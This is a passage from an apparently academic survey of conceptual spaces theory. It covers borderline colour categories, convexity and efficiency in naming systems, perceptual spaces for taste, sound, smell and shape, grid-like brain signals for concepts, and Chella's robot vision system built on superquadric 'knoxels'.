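The nearest-prototype rule gives colour categories sharp borders, but people hesitate over a range of colours between green and blue. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) describes colour categories as having stable centres and gradual, variable borders.

Igor Douven, Lieven Decock, Richard Dietz and Paul Égré proposed a way to derive such borders in 2013. Because people usually accept many shades as typical green, their method replaces the single prototype with a region of typical shades. It draws a Voronoi tessellation using one typical shade for each colour word, then repeats this for every other possible choice of shades. A shade is clearly green if it always falls in the green cell, and borderline if it does so for only some choices. The proportion of choices that put it there gives its degree of greenness.

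Suppose typical greens lie anywhere from 2 to 4 on a scale, and typical blues from 8 to 10. If we choose one typical green and one typical blue, the border lies halfway between them, so it can fall anywhere from 5 to 7. A shade at 5 is always green and one at 7 is always blue. If all choices are equally likely, a shade at 6 is green to degree 0.5. At 5.5 the degree is 0.875, because only an eighth of the choices put the border below that point. Greenness therefore falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end.

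Douven and three colleagues tested this in 2017. They had people identify typical blues and greens, used these to calculate how green or blue the shades in between should be, and asked for judgements of those shades. The judgements supported the predictions. This is much stronger evidence than fitting a curve to the borderline judgements themselves, because the researchers measured the typical shades separately. However, the study covers only the border between blue and green.

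Douven had already tried the method on shapes in 2016, using containers that ranged from vases to bowls. He built the space from similarity judgements and again predicted degrees of membership successfully. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) note in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* that the containers people considered typical of a category formed mostly convex regions in this space.

### Why colour categories might be convex

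One explanation is that convex categories are easier to learn. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik tested this with artificial neural networks in 2020. They invented many ways of dividing CIELAB space into seven categories and gave each category $X$ a degree of convexity,

$$\frac{|X|}{|\text{hull}(X)|}$$

where $\text{hull}(X)$ is the smallest convex region that contains $X$. If a category has 60 points and its hull has 80, its degree is 0.75. They trained networks to name points of the space and, after a fixed amount of training, tested them on points they had not seen. The more convex the system, the more accurate the network. Convexity predicted accuracy better than the other simple geometrical properties they measured, and the result held when they controlled for whether flat borders could separate the categories.

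The networks learned from colour coordinates alone, so they couldn't have picked up a preference for convexity from human speech. But they might learn convex categories easily for reasons that don't apply to people. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review the human evidence in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, though most of it concerns words and rules for quantities. In simple rule-learning experiments, adults and baboons both learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones. In a large 2026 study with made-up words, adults learned "between 3 and 6" better than "an even number", but this advantage appeared only when the researchers controlled for differences in learning strategy.

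The main rival explanation is efficient communication. In 2007, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal found that dividing colour space into three to six categories to maximise well-formedness produced systems resembling those of some languages in the survey. They also found that, for most languages, shifting every category border by the same number of steps around the hue circle made the system less well-formed.

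More recent work measures efficiency in bits. A language is complex if its words carry a lot of information about what the speaker has in mind, and accurate if the listener can infer a lot about the actual colour from them. An efficient language is as accurate as its complexity allows. If speakers always use the same word for a given colour, complexity depends only on how often they use each word. Two equally common words give a complexity of one bit, and four give two bits, whatever the shapes of their regions. Shape affects accuracy, because a listener can guess the colour better if everything the word covers looks alike. This tends to favour convex categories but doesn't require them.

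Imel and Zaslavsky showed that neither convexity nor efficiency guarantees the other. For example, two friends might need just two words, one for walking forwards or backwards and one for turning left or right. Neither word covers a convex region on a circle of directions, yet the pair can be perfectly efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky also generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour-naming systems and found that many were very inefficient.

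They then compared the real systems with 39 rotated versions of each. The real system was more efficient than all its rotations in 93 per cent of languages, but more convex than all of them in only 13 per cent. The rotated systems were highly convex too, so convexity does little to determine where the borders lie. Gärdenfors already accepts that convexity isn't enough to make a category natural, and rotation can't properly test whether convexity is necessary, because rotating a system largely preserves the shape of its categories. But the most efficient systems were also mostly convex, so efficiency can explain both the convexity and the borders.

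Efficiency also depends on how often people need to talk about something, which helps explain why languages in cold places are less likely to have one word for both snow and ice. Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, had more and finer colour words when researchers returned to its speakers after 40 years, but its colour naming was still nearly optimal. Outside colour, Imel and Zaslavsky mention Northern Paiute, which uses the same word for a grandparent and a grandchild, though they lie on opposite sides of the speaker on a family tree. Gärdenfors could say that the relevant dimension is the number of generations between two people, which would make the region convex, but this is another choice of dimension made after seeing the word.

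How the two accounts relate is still unsettled. Koshevoy and Szymanik found in 2025 that more convex systems also tend to be more efficient, but Imel and Zaslavsky object that their sample left out convex systems that were far from efficient. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld identified two important conditions under which convexity and efficiency go together. The pattern of what people need to talk about should itself be convex, and different things should have distinct meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call most explanations in this field "how-possibly" explanations. Such explanations show that a pressure such as easy learning could produce a universal pattern, but not that it did so in real languages. They propose removing one pressure at a time from models and experiments to see which ones are necessary for the pattern.

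### Taste, musical sound and smell

Taste maps depend heavily on which substances people taste. An experiment with only salt, sour, sweet and bitter substances can make Henning's tetrahedron look complete. When the food scientist Shizuko Yamaguchi included monosodium glutamate, which has the savoury taste called umami, the glutamate fell outside the tetrahedron. A few dimensions may still be enough, but a map can show a basic taste only if the experiment includes it.

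Low-dimensional maps work better for musical sound, though the map depends on the musical context. In 1979, Krumhansl played listeners a scale or chord to establish a key, then asked them how similar two notes were. On the resulting map, notes from the key's central chord lay close together near the tip of a cone, the other notes of the scale lay farther out, and notes outside the key lay farther still. Listeners also judged two notes more similar when a note outside the key came before a central one than when the order was reversed. So Tversky's asymmetry occurs in perception too, and a map made from averages of the two orders would hide it.

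Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a trumpet from a violin playing the same note, also has a few shared dimensions. In 1995 Stephen McAdams and colleagues had 88 listeners compare 18 synthesised instrument sounds, and three dimensions accounted for much of the listeners' judgements. They correspond roughly to how suddenly the sound begins, how much of its energy is at high frequencies, and how its mixture of frequencies changes. The model fitted better when each sound also had a number for its own peculiarities, such as the clunk at the end of a harpsichord note. This number increases the sound's distance from every other sound, much like Tversky's distinctive features.

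Smell is harder to map than colour. Human colour vision starts with three kinds of cone cell, but the nose has about 400 kinds of receptor. The brain may combine their signals into fewer perceptual dimensions, but nobody has found a small set that researchers agree on. The most consistent dimension is pleasantness, which does little to distinguish a rose from fresh bread because both smell pleasant.

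In one collection of odour descriptions, the number of dimensions found depended heavily on the method of analysis. The collection records how well 146 terms, such as "fruity" and "burnt", describe each of more than a hundred smells. Koulakov and colleagues (2011) argued that the smells lie close to a curved two-dimensional surface. Castro and colleagues (2013) used a method that breaks the data into additive parts and described the same collection with ten dimensions, which they treated as categories such as "fragrant" and "minty". The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a curved surface can pass through many dimensions. But someone who needs to list the quality dimensions of smell would get quite different answers from them.

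A useful measure of distance may exist even without a short list of dimensions. Ravia and colleagues (2020) predicted how alike two mixtures smell from features of their molecules, and used the predictions to create pairs of mixtures that shared no ingredients but that people could hardly tell apart. This supports the idea that smells have a geometry, but we can't tell from these chemical measurements which dimensions a person perceives.

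### Shapes by sight and by touch

Shape is easier to study when the experimenter restricts the set of shapes. In 1970, Shepard and Susan Chipman had people compare the shapes of 15 American states, first from the names alone and then from outlines. The two sets of judgements were very similar, so people's memories of the shapes preserved much of the similarity they saw in the outlines. Wider collections need more dimensions. Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) combined more than a hundred measurements of animal silhouettes into a 22-dimensional space that predicted human judgements well. For whole objects, where shape is only one domain among several, Hebart and colleagues (2020) used about 1.5 million judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. They needed 49 dimensions for 1,854 objects, and many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "food-related" or "round". That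 is far fewer dimensions than objects, but many more than the three needed for colour.

The apple from the first section also has a shape that people can both see and feel, and the theory requires a link between the seen shape and the felt one. Nina Gaissert, Christian Wallraven and Heinrich Bülthoff tested for this link in 2010 with novel shell-like objects. They generated them by varying three numbers in a formula, so they knew exactly where each object belonged in a three-dimensional space. Some participants saw pictures or turned virtual models on a screen, and others felt plastic models without seeing them. Everyone rated how similar pairs of objects were.

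The maps from sight and touch were very similar, and both recovered the arrangement of the objects in the original space. When the objects varied in all three numbers, touch did slightly better than sight. This is surprising, because people have to feel a shape piece by piece but can see most of it at once.

Sight and touch could produce matching maps without sharing one space. If each sense separately represents shapes accurately, their maps will agree because they match the same objects. Gaissert and Wallraven later found nearly identical maps for real seashells, rather than shapes generated from a formula, and people's categories formed regions in both maps. But each sense could still have measured the shells' shapes separately. Stronger evidence for a shared space would be a distortion that appears in both maps but not in the objects, or a category that someone learns by touch and can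 then apply by sight without further training.

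## Evidence from the brain

Behavioural experiments left open whether sight and touch share one space of shapes or have separate spaces that match. Brain recordings might settle such questions. They are also evidence about whether minds use conceptual spaces at all. That evidence is strong for sensation and movement but much less consistent for concepts.

### Maps and populations of cells

Parts of the brain are organised as topographic maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the skin, the retina or the organ of hearing. Each position along the cochlea, the spiral tube in the inner ear, responds best to a different frequency, and the auditory cortex preserves this order. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, has aligned layers for sight, hearing and touch, so a flash and a click from the same place activate corresponding positions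 in different layers. This alignment resembles the shared space of the senses that Gärdenfors described.

Gärdenfors wrote in 2024 that topographic maps correspond to domains, since most of them represent a single sense. But these maps mostly follow the layout of the sense organ, which can differ from the layout of perceived qualities. For example, the cochlea arranges tones by frequency, but listeners hear a note as more similar to its octave than to many notes in between, so a map of frequencies does not capture how similar pitches sound.

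Most of what the brain represents has no such visible layout, but it can still have a geometry. In the motor cortex, each cell fires most before arm movements in its own preferred direction and less before other movements. No single cell specifies the movement. The cells specify it jointly, in what neuroscientists call a population code. To read the code, we draw an arrow $u_i$ in each cell's preferred direction, multiply it by the cell's firing rate $r_i$, and add up the results:

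$$v=\sum_i r_i\,u_i$$

Suppose one cell prefers movements to the right and another prefers movements upwards. Each fires at up to 20 spikes per second, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the movement. Before a movement at 60 degrees above the horizontal, the first cell fires at 10 spikes per second and the second at about 17.3. Adding an arrow of length 10 to the right and an arrow of length 17.3 upwards gives an arrow at 60 degrees, the direction of the movement. If the first cell fired faster than the second, the arrow would point more to the right than upwards. Real populations have many more cells than needed, so noise in any one cell has little effect.

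*Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) generalizes from such codes and proposes that psychological spaces emerge from neural ones through a reduction in dimensions that preserves similarity. For example, the activity of a hundred motor cells is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. But if the activity depends only on where the arm is about to go, the possible points form a surface with just two or three dimensions. Similar patterns of firing also produce similar movements.

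For perception, Balkenius and Gärdenfors cite a study by Young and Yamane, who recorded from many cells in two regions of the macaque brain while the monkeys looked at faces. Multidimensional scaling showed that two dimensions explained most of the variation in each region, and faces that lay close together shared features such as the amount of hair. Balkenius and Gärdenfors warn against taking the number two seriously, because monkeys that had to tell more kinds of face apart might use more dimensions. Similarly, the monkeys in the best-known motor experiments moved their arms in a plane, so it isn't surprising to find two dimensions in the brain.

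### Why the reduction can preserve categories

A cell with a preferred stimulus works much like the radial basis units described earlier, with that stimulus as its prototype. Edelman's chorus transform describes things by their similarities to several prototypes. Suppose three cells have prototypes at 0, 2 and 4 on some scale, and each responds with strength $e^{-d^2/4}$ to a stimulus at distance $d$ from its prototype. The table shows their responses to three stimuli.

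| Stimulus | Cell at 0 | Cell at 2 | Cell at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The cell with the nearest prototype is always the most active, so the responses preserve the borders of the Voronoi tessellation. The stimulus at 1 lies on a border, so two cells respond to it equally. The code preserves distances only roughly. The stimuli at 1 and 3 are four times as far apart as those at 1 and 1.5, but their rows in the table are only about 3.4 times as far apart. A stimulus at 20 would barely activate any of the cells, so the code needs prototypes throughout the range it has to represent.

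Balkenius and Gärdenfors argue that codes that preserve betweenness also help a creature act, so brains would have reason to use them even without language. If an object lies between two others, the movement needed to reach it should lie between the movements that reach those two. Under ideal conditions, someone who has learned to reach three points on a table could reach any other point by interpolating or extrapolating from them. The resulting movement may be slightly off, but it is a good starting point for practice.

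Colour shows that the brain can also change the shape of a space. The human retina has three kinds of cone cell, so the possible responses fill a cube with one axis for each kind. Perceived colours form roughly a double cone, with white and black at the tips and a circle of hues around the middle. A single cone cell can't separate colour from brightness, because a dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to can produce the same response as a brighter light at another wavelength. On the leading account, the brain compares responses from different kinds of cone cell to compute red against green, blue against yellow, and black against white. Both spaces have three dimensions, but the circle of hues does not exist in the receptors or in the physical spectrum.

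Listing a person's receptors is therefore not enough to identify their quality dimensions. Balkenius and Gärdenfors say that the neural code for most psychological spaces is unknown. They mention a proposal that the levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline form the three axes of a space of emotions, with fear at high dopamine and low levels of the other two. When they wrote, nobody had tested how this space relates to the psychological space of emotions. Their argument makes it plausible that ordinary neurons could implement conceptual spaces, but it doesn't show that neurons implement one for "apple", since population codes can carry many other kinds of information equally well.

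### The navigation system and concepts

A bolder hypothesis is that the brain might map concepts in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, contains place cells. In a rat, each place cell fires when the animal is in one particular part of a room. The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many locations that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other. Together, the two kinds of cell represent where the animal is and support calculations of distance and direction.

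*Navigating cognition* (Bellmund, Gärdenfors, Moser and Doeller, 2018) proposed that the brain's navigation system also maps conceptual spaces. Edvard Moser had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, and Christian Doeller had developed a way to look for them in human brain scans. On their account, place cells could indicate a position in a space of, say, sizes and weights, and grid cells could supply its coordinates. Gärdenfors later wrote that grid cells seem to function as a "universal coordinate system" for different conceptual spaces.

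Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The smallest unit of such a scan contains a vast number of neurons, so a scan can't show individual grid cells. Doeller and his colleagues relied on the shared orientation of neighbouring cells. A triangular lattice has three axes, and someone can move either way along each, which gives six directions 60 degrees apart. If the population is more active during movement along an axis than between axes, the signal should vary with the direction of movement $\theta$ as

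$$s(\theta)=b+a\cos\bigl(6(\theta-\varphi)\bigr)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the orientation of the person's grid, $b$ is the average signal and $a$ is the strength of the sixfold effect. If $\varphi$ is 10 degrees, the signal peaks at 10, 70, 130 degrees and so on, and is lowest halfway between peaks. Researchers estimate $\varphi$ from one part of the data and test the effect in another, because the best-fitting orientation will produce some apparent effect even in pure noise. They also test for fourfold, fivefold or sevenfold patterns, which grid cells should not produce. *Unmasking selective path integration deficits in Alzheimer's disease risk carriers* describes a variant that compares detailed patterns of activity, which should be more alike for directions 60 or 120 degrees apart than for those 30 or 90 degrees apart.

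Discover Magazine reports that for its 2010 study, Doeller's team scanned 42 volunteers as they explored a virtual arena and put objects back where they belonged. The sixfold signal was strongest in the right entorhinal cortex, but it also appeared in parietal, temporal and prefrontal regions.

### Birds with long necks

In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu and her colleagues at Oxford used drawings of a bird instead of an arena. The drawings varied in neck length and leg length, so each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space and a gradual change in shape was a movement through it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016), 28 people trained for several hours on a computer game in which they reshaped the bird. A symbol appeared when the bird reached certain proportions, like a landmark at a particular place in a room.

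According to Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, participants in the scanner watched the bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and then chose the symbol they would have reached. The fMRI signal showed the sixfold pattern as the ratio between the changes in neck and legs varied. The pattern appeared in much the same regions as during virtual navigation, and its orientation was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain* explains that Constantinescu's team used one map only to select regions, then separately tested whether the grid angle in one scan matched the angle in another.

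A result of this kind is evidence about distances as well as directions. Suppose the horizontal axis is leg length and the vertical axis is neck length. A change that adds equally to both has a direction of 45 degrees. If the brain gave neck length twice the weight, the same change would have a direction of about 63 degrees. That shift of 18 degrees is more than half the 30 degrees between a peak and a trough of the sixfold signal, and other directions would shift by other amounts. The experimenters' scaling therefore has to be reasonably close to the brain's for a clear sixfold pattern to appear.

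Separate evidence comes from work by Stephanie Theves and her colleagues, cited in *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the Human Brain* (Bokeria, Henson and Mok, 2021), in which the hippocampus tracked distances in a learned conceptual space. In a 2020 study, Theves and her colleagues taught people categories that depended on two features of an object but not on a third. The hippocampal signal reflected distances along the two relevant features but not the third. This fits Gärdenfors' idea of salience weights, since an irrelevant feature should get little weight. It also makes it less likely that the signal merely reflected how different two pictures looked.

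### Later studies

Later studies replaced the birds with other materials, and the clearest success in the entorhinal cortex came with invented objects called Greebles. In *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025) had 33 people adjust the lengths of two parts of a Greeble until it matched a target. The participants did not know that they were moving through a two-dimensional space. A sixfold signal appeared in the right entorhinal cortex, with an effect size (the average effect divided by its spread across people) of about 0.6. There was no significant fourfold, fivefold or sevenfold signal. But the researchers made this comparison in a region they had selected because it showed the sixfold pattern, which probably makes that pattern look stronger and more specific than it is.

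Other studies found the signal mainly outside the entorhinal cortex. In *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024), Liang, Wu and colleagues taught 38 people the competence and trustworthiness of six fictional characters, with each trait shown as the height of a bar. The scanner task closely followed the one with birds. The researchers estimated the grid's orientation from a region at the front of the brain and found matching signals in the prefrontal and left entorhinal cortex. But when they estimated it from the entorhinal cortex itself, they found no matching signal there, even with a more lenient test. People with a stronger signal also did no better in the scanner task, unlike in the bird study.

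Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, studied emotions, which are closer to the concepts people already have. Psychologists often describe emotions by two dimensions, valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated someone feels). During a brain scan, eighteen people watched one facial expression change into another, or read two phrases that suggested different emotions. They then judged whether valence or arousal had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. After the scan they rated every face and phrase, and the average ratings were used to calculate the direction of each change in valence and arousal.

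In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe, activity patterns were slightly more alike for changes aligned with the same grid. The average correlation was 0.0801 for aligned pairs and 0.0729 for misaligned ones. This difference of 0.0072 is tiny but was fairly consistent across people, with an effect size of 0.78. None of the five other periodicities showed the effect. Aligned pairs more often involved the same emotions, but a difference of 0.0062 remained when Ma and Kragel matched the pairs on this and other features. The entorhinal cortex showed no effect, with a difference of −0.0002.

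The most interesting result for Gärdenfors' theory is that an orientation estimated from phrases predicted the pattern for faces, and vice versa. We would expect this if both kinds of input lead to one space of emotions. However, when Ma and Kragel instead built the space by applying multidimensional scaling to ratings of categories such as "happy" and "afraid", the orientation carried over from phrases to faces but not from faces to phrases. The group's average ratings also fitted brain activity better than each person's own ratings did. Ma and Kragel suggest that individual ratings are noisier, which is reasonable, but a theory about the spaces in individual minds would be better supported if individual ratings predicted more.

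### Whether the signal does any work

A grid-like signal could be present in the brain without helping people think. Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*. Their 48 participants moved coloured shields to block attacks on a planet. Each colour had its own target location, and occasionally all the targets rotated together by 90 degrees without warning. A participant who noticed the change for one colour could work out the new target locations for the others.

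If a grid is attached to the arrangement of targets, it should rotate with them. Because the lattice looks the same after every 60-degree turn, a 90-degree rotation puts its axes 30 degrees away from the old ones, and the old peaks become troughs. Yu and colleagues found this reversal in the right posterior parietal cortex, with an effect size of 0.39. They found no reliable grid-like signal in the entorhinal cortex, and a whole-brain search showed no sixfold signal there even at a very liberal threshold.

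The timing counted against the idea that the rotation helped people adapt. Participants improved within the first few trials after a change, but the rotation in the parietal signal was detectable only by trials 15 to 21, after performance had levelled off. People with a stronger signal did not adapt better either. Yu and colleagues allow that the signal may be an "incidental by-product" of how the brain handles two-dimensional tasks. Their task used positions on a screen, so the findings don't rule out a role for such codes in concepts, but they show that finding the code isn't enough to explain the behaviour.

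Studies differ on whether people with a stronger sixfold signal perform better or worse. Graichen, Linder and colleagues (2025), in *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation*, measured people's eye movements as they looked at pictures. They found a sixfold signal in the left entorhinal cortex in two separate data sets, with 29 and 20 people in the main analyses. In the larger set, people with a stronger signal remembered the pictures less well, with a correlation of −0.51. Some earlier navigation studies found that people with stronger signals performed better, while another found the opposite.

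### How reliable the signal is

In *Failure to replicate detection of grid-cell like representations in human fMRI* (2025), Kransberg, Markus and colleagues in Oslo reported that they could not find the signal. They scanned 64 adults aged 18 to 78 as they moved passively through a virtual room and tried to remember where objects were. The average strength of the sixfold effect was 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.091 between people. These figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.025, so an effect size above about 0.3 would be hard to reconcile with the data. Effect sizes in the positive studies described here range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

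This is a conference abstract with preliminary results and few details of the analysis. The task involved navigation rather than concepts, and participants watched the movement without controlling it, so the result doesn't directly contradict the bird study. But the evidence for grid cells is strongest in navigation, and the studies of concepts use the same kind of test. If that test can miss a signal in 64 people watching movement through a room, a negative result for concepts is hard to interpret, and a positive one needs to be replicated.

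A scan could miss real grid cells for ordinary reasons. Ma and Kragel had a weaker and noisier signal in the entorhinal cortex than in the prefrontal cortex. Yu and colleagues point out that groups of grid cells with different orientations may lie so close together that their effects cancel in a scan. Noise is not always a convincing explanation, though. Liang and colleagues also had noisier data from the entorhinal cortex, but found no relation between the noise and the strength of the sixfold signal.

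Researchers can also choose whether to examine the left entorhinal cortex, the right or both, and how to define the regions and the space. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, the sighted comparison group showed a significant signal only when the researchers analysed the two sides of the entorhinal cortex separately, not when they combined them. Analysing the sides separately can be sensible, since they may have different orientations. But if someone runs five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent.

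Small samples make this worse. With 18 people, the effect size has to exceed about 0.41 to be significant in a one-sided test like Ma and Kragel's. Any significant effect reported by a study of this size will therefore be fairly large, even if the true effect is small. The control periodicities and the agreement between several laboratories make it unlikely that the sixfold signal is only noise. There is much weaker evidence that the signal reliably appears in the entorhinal cortex when people think about concepts.

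### From two dimensions to an apple

Nearly all these tasks have exactly two dimensions, which the experimenters chose and often spent hours teaching. The concept of an apple involves three dimensions for colour alone, plus others for taste, shape, size and texture. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* cautions that nobody knows how the findings generalise to less constrained tasks. Kim and Maguire (2019) note in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?* that researchers have mainly studied grid cells on flat surfaces. In three dimensions, the cells could fire in several different lattice patterns, and Kim and Maguire found that the usual test based on direction was sensitive to only one of the types they considered.

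Liang and colleagues also made competence and trustworthiness independent and gave them the same scale. Outside the laboratory, people's impressions of the two may be correlated, and some parts of the space may matter more than others. Grid cells in animals can produce distorted lattices in irregular surroundings, and these lattices no longer give a sixfold signal. The participants imagined bars changing height, so the signal in the study could also reflect the bars rather than the social qualities they represented.

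Vowels offer a more natural test because speakers have spent their lives learning them, and two frequencies are mostly enough to tell them apart. Kaya and colleagues played 22 Italian speakers short sounds that glided in 30 directions through the space defined by these two frequencies, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. They found no dominant sixfold pattern. Instead, the responses seemed to reflect the phonetic features of the sounds and their positions in vowel space. Scalp recordings may miss signals from deep in the brain, so grid cells could still have been active. But a code based on phonetic features would suit Gärdenfors's theory just as well as a grid, because the theory requires only suitable dimensions and distances.

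The hexagonal pattern may even be a problem for Gärdenfors. The sixfold test uses angles and rotations that belong to Euclidean geometry, while he uses city-block distance between separate domains. In 2020, Simone Viganò and Manuela Piazza reported a grid-like signal for categories of objects that differed in size and in the pitch of a sound, which are clearly separate domains. If the grid determines how similar the objects seem, his rule for combining domains is wrong in this case. He could reply that the grid only supplies coordinates, and that another process calculates similarity from them. Ma and Kragel acknowledge that their own design can't fully separate the two kinds of distance.

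Bokeria and colleagues found a more specific weakness in that study of size and pitch. Its four categories formed a square, so people could "move" between them only in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Only opposite directions differ by a multiple of 60 degrees, and movements in opposite directions, such as from DUN to GAL and from GAL to DUN, involve the same two categories. A region that only recognised the categories would therefore respond similarly to both movements, without any grid. Bokeria and colleagues add that Tversky and Gati found their violations of the triangle inequality with similar two-dimensional stimuli, so the brain researchers still have to answer that older objection.

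### Evidence that would favour conceptual spaces

To count as evidence for conceptual spaces, a neural code must at least preserve the structure of the space. A vector code alone is not enough, because the random codes of vector-symbolic architectures are also vectors but don't capture similarity. *Episodic representation* describes the requirement as a correspondence between distances in the space and distances between patterns of place-cell activity. In *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps*, Ottink, de Haas and Doeller (2025) found that the similarity between hippocampal patterns for objects in a virtual environment scaled with the distance between the objects' locations.

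For concepts, researchers would need to estimate the space from one set of judgements and then predict brain activity for things outside that set. If a person's judgements of apples, pears and lemons determine where a quince should lie, the neural pattern for a quince should lie there too. The same few dimensions should still predict the neural patterns as researchers add more fruit. The predictions should also be more accurate than those of a rival model that uses many more dimensions or a simple list of features, because a flexible enough model will fit almost any recording to some extent.

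Gärdenfors' theory also predicts how neural distances should change with the task. If someone switches from choosing apples for jam to packing them in a box, taste should matter less and size more, so distances should shrink along taste and stretch along size. Theves and her colleagues' result is an encouraging step in this direction. Testing Gärdenfors' account of concepts would also require items between known examples. The neural patterns for blends of two fruits in the same category should stay inside that category's region, including for categories people learned outside the laboratory. A grid-like signal can't show this, because it would be the same wherever the borders between categories lay.

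Finally, the code would have to affect what people do. Ma and Kragel note that fMRI can't show whether a region is necessary for organising emotions, and they recommend experiments that disturb its activity. An experiment on categories could shift the neural pattern for a fruit towards the pattern for "lemon". If this made people more likely to call the fruit a lemon, and an equally large shift in another direction did not, that would be much stronger evidence that people use the space to categorise.

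## Robots and other systems built on conceptual spaces

The builder of a robot can read and change every coordinate of its conceptual space, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The builder can therefore test whether the steps from sensor to word work together. Testing the same robot with and without the space can also help show whether the space is worth building.

### From camera to knoxel

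The most detailed system of this kind comes from Antonio Chella's group at the University of Palermo. *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 2001) describes a conceptual space placed between the camera and a store of logical statements. Low-level vision programs find edges, contours and textures in the image, and others fit simple solid shapes to the objects in view. Each fitted shape becomes a point in the space.

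The shapes are superquadrics, a family that includes balls, boxes, cylinders and the shapes in between. The points on the surface of a superquadric are

$$x=a_x\cos^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta\,\cos^{\varepsilon_2}\!\omega,\quad y=a_y\cos^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta\,\sin^{\varepsilon_2}\!\omega,\quad z=a_z\sin^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta$$

Here $\eta$ and $\omega$ work like latitude and longitude. A negative number raised to a power keeps its minus sign. The lengths $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ set the size along the three axes, and the exponents $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ set how square or round the shape is. With equal lengths and both exponents at 1, the shape is a ball. With both exponents near 0 it is a box, and with $\varepsilon_1$ near 0 and $\varepsilon_2$ at 1 it is an upright cylinder.

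These five numbers describe the shape. Three more give the position of its centre and another three its orientation, so each shape is a point with 11 coordinates. Chella and colleagues call such a point a "knoxel", by analogy with "pixel". An apple 8 centimetres wide becomes a ball with all three lengths at 4 and both exponents at 1, without the dip at the stalk. The knoxel has no coordinates for colour or taste, so the robot could not tell this apple from an orange of the same size.

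The distance between two knoxels $k$ and $k'$ is

$$d(k,k')=w_s\,|k_{\text{shape}}-k'_{\text{shape}}|+w_d\,|k_{\text{place}}-k'_{\text{place}}|$$

This is Gärdenfors' rule for distance across two domains. If a robot needs a ball and the ball's location doesn't matter, the robot can set $w_d$ to 0.

Similar things don't always get similar coordinates, though. A box with side lengths (10, 5, 5) is the same object as one with lengths (5, 10, 5) turned by 90 degrees, yet their shape coordinates are about 7.1 apart. A designer could require the longest side to come first, but then a tiny measuring error could swap the sides of a nearly square box and change its recorded orientation by 90 degrees.

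Chella and colleagues found that a single-layer perceptron, a very simple neural network, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart in this space. Such a perceptron draws flat borders, so the regions it marks out are convex, and the result shows that convex regions are good enough for sorting these shapes. They also conclude that each kind of shape forms a convex set. This doesn't follow, because a flat border can also separate a set that isn't convex, such as a crescent of points, from a distant point.

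### Hammers, motion and attention

Most objects need more than one superquadric. The system represents a hammer as two knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head, and the concept "hammer" is a set of such pairs. The positions of the knoxels capture how the parts are arranged, so the system doesn't have to store separately that the head sits at the end of the handle.

This works, but it loses some of the geometry. A pair of points isn't itself a point in the 11-dimensional space. It could be a point in a 22-dimensional space, but then a stool with three legs and a seat would need 44 dimensions, and one with four legs would need 55. The formula above gives no distance between the two stools, though they are obviously similar.

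To find a hammer, the system moves a focus of attention through the space. If it finds a knoxel that could be a handle, it uses its stored description of hammers to look for a head at a suitable place nearby. Chella and colleagues call this the linguistic mode. In the associative mode, the system relies on experience, so if it has often seen hammers next to boxes, it looks for a box after finding a hammer. They implemented both modes with a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and completes them from fragments. Time delays in the network let one pattern trigger the next.

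Chella and Gaglio (2008), in *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, explain how the space represents motion. They treat each of the 11 numbers as a function of time and break it into waves of different frequencies, as a Fourier transform does. For example, if a ball bobs up and down around a height of 100 centimetres, its height might be

$$p_z(t)=100+20\cos(2\pi t/T)$$

where $T$ is the time one bob takes. The single coordinate for height becomes several, with 100 for the constant part, 20 for the slowest wave and 0 for the faster ones. A ball at rest has 0 for every wave, so the old space survives as a part of the new one. A whole simple movement is now one point, and similar movements lie close together. The price is again more dimensions, since four components for each number turn 11 coordinates into 44.

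A situation is a set of knoxels that occur together, such as a moving robot and an obstacle. An action takes the robot from one situation to another. In the symbolic part of the system, the action "avoid" has a blocked path as its precondition and a free path as its effect. *Understanding dynamic scenes* (Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, 2000) applied the approach to a vision system for observing people as they move and interact.

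### A sentence in the museum

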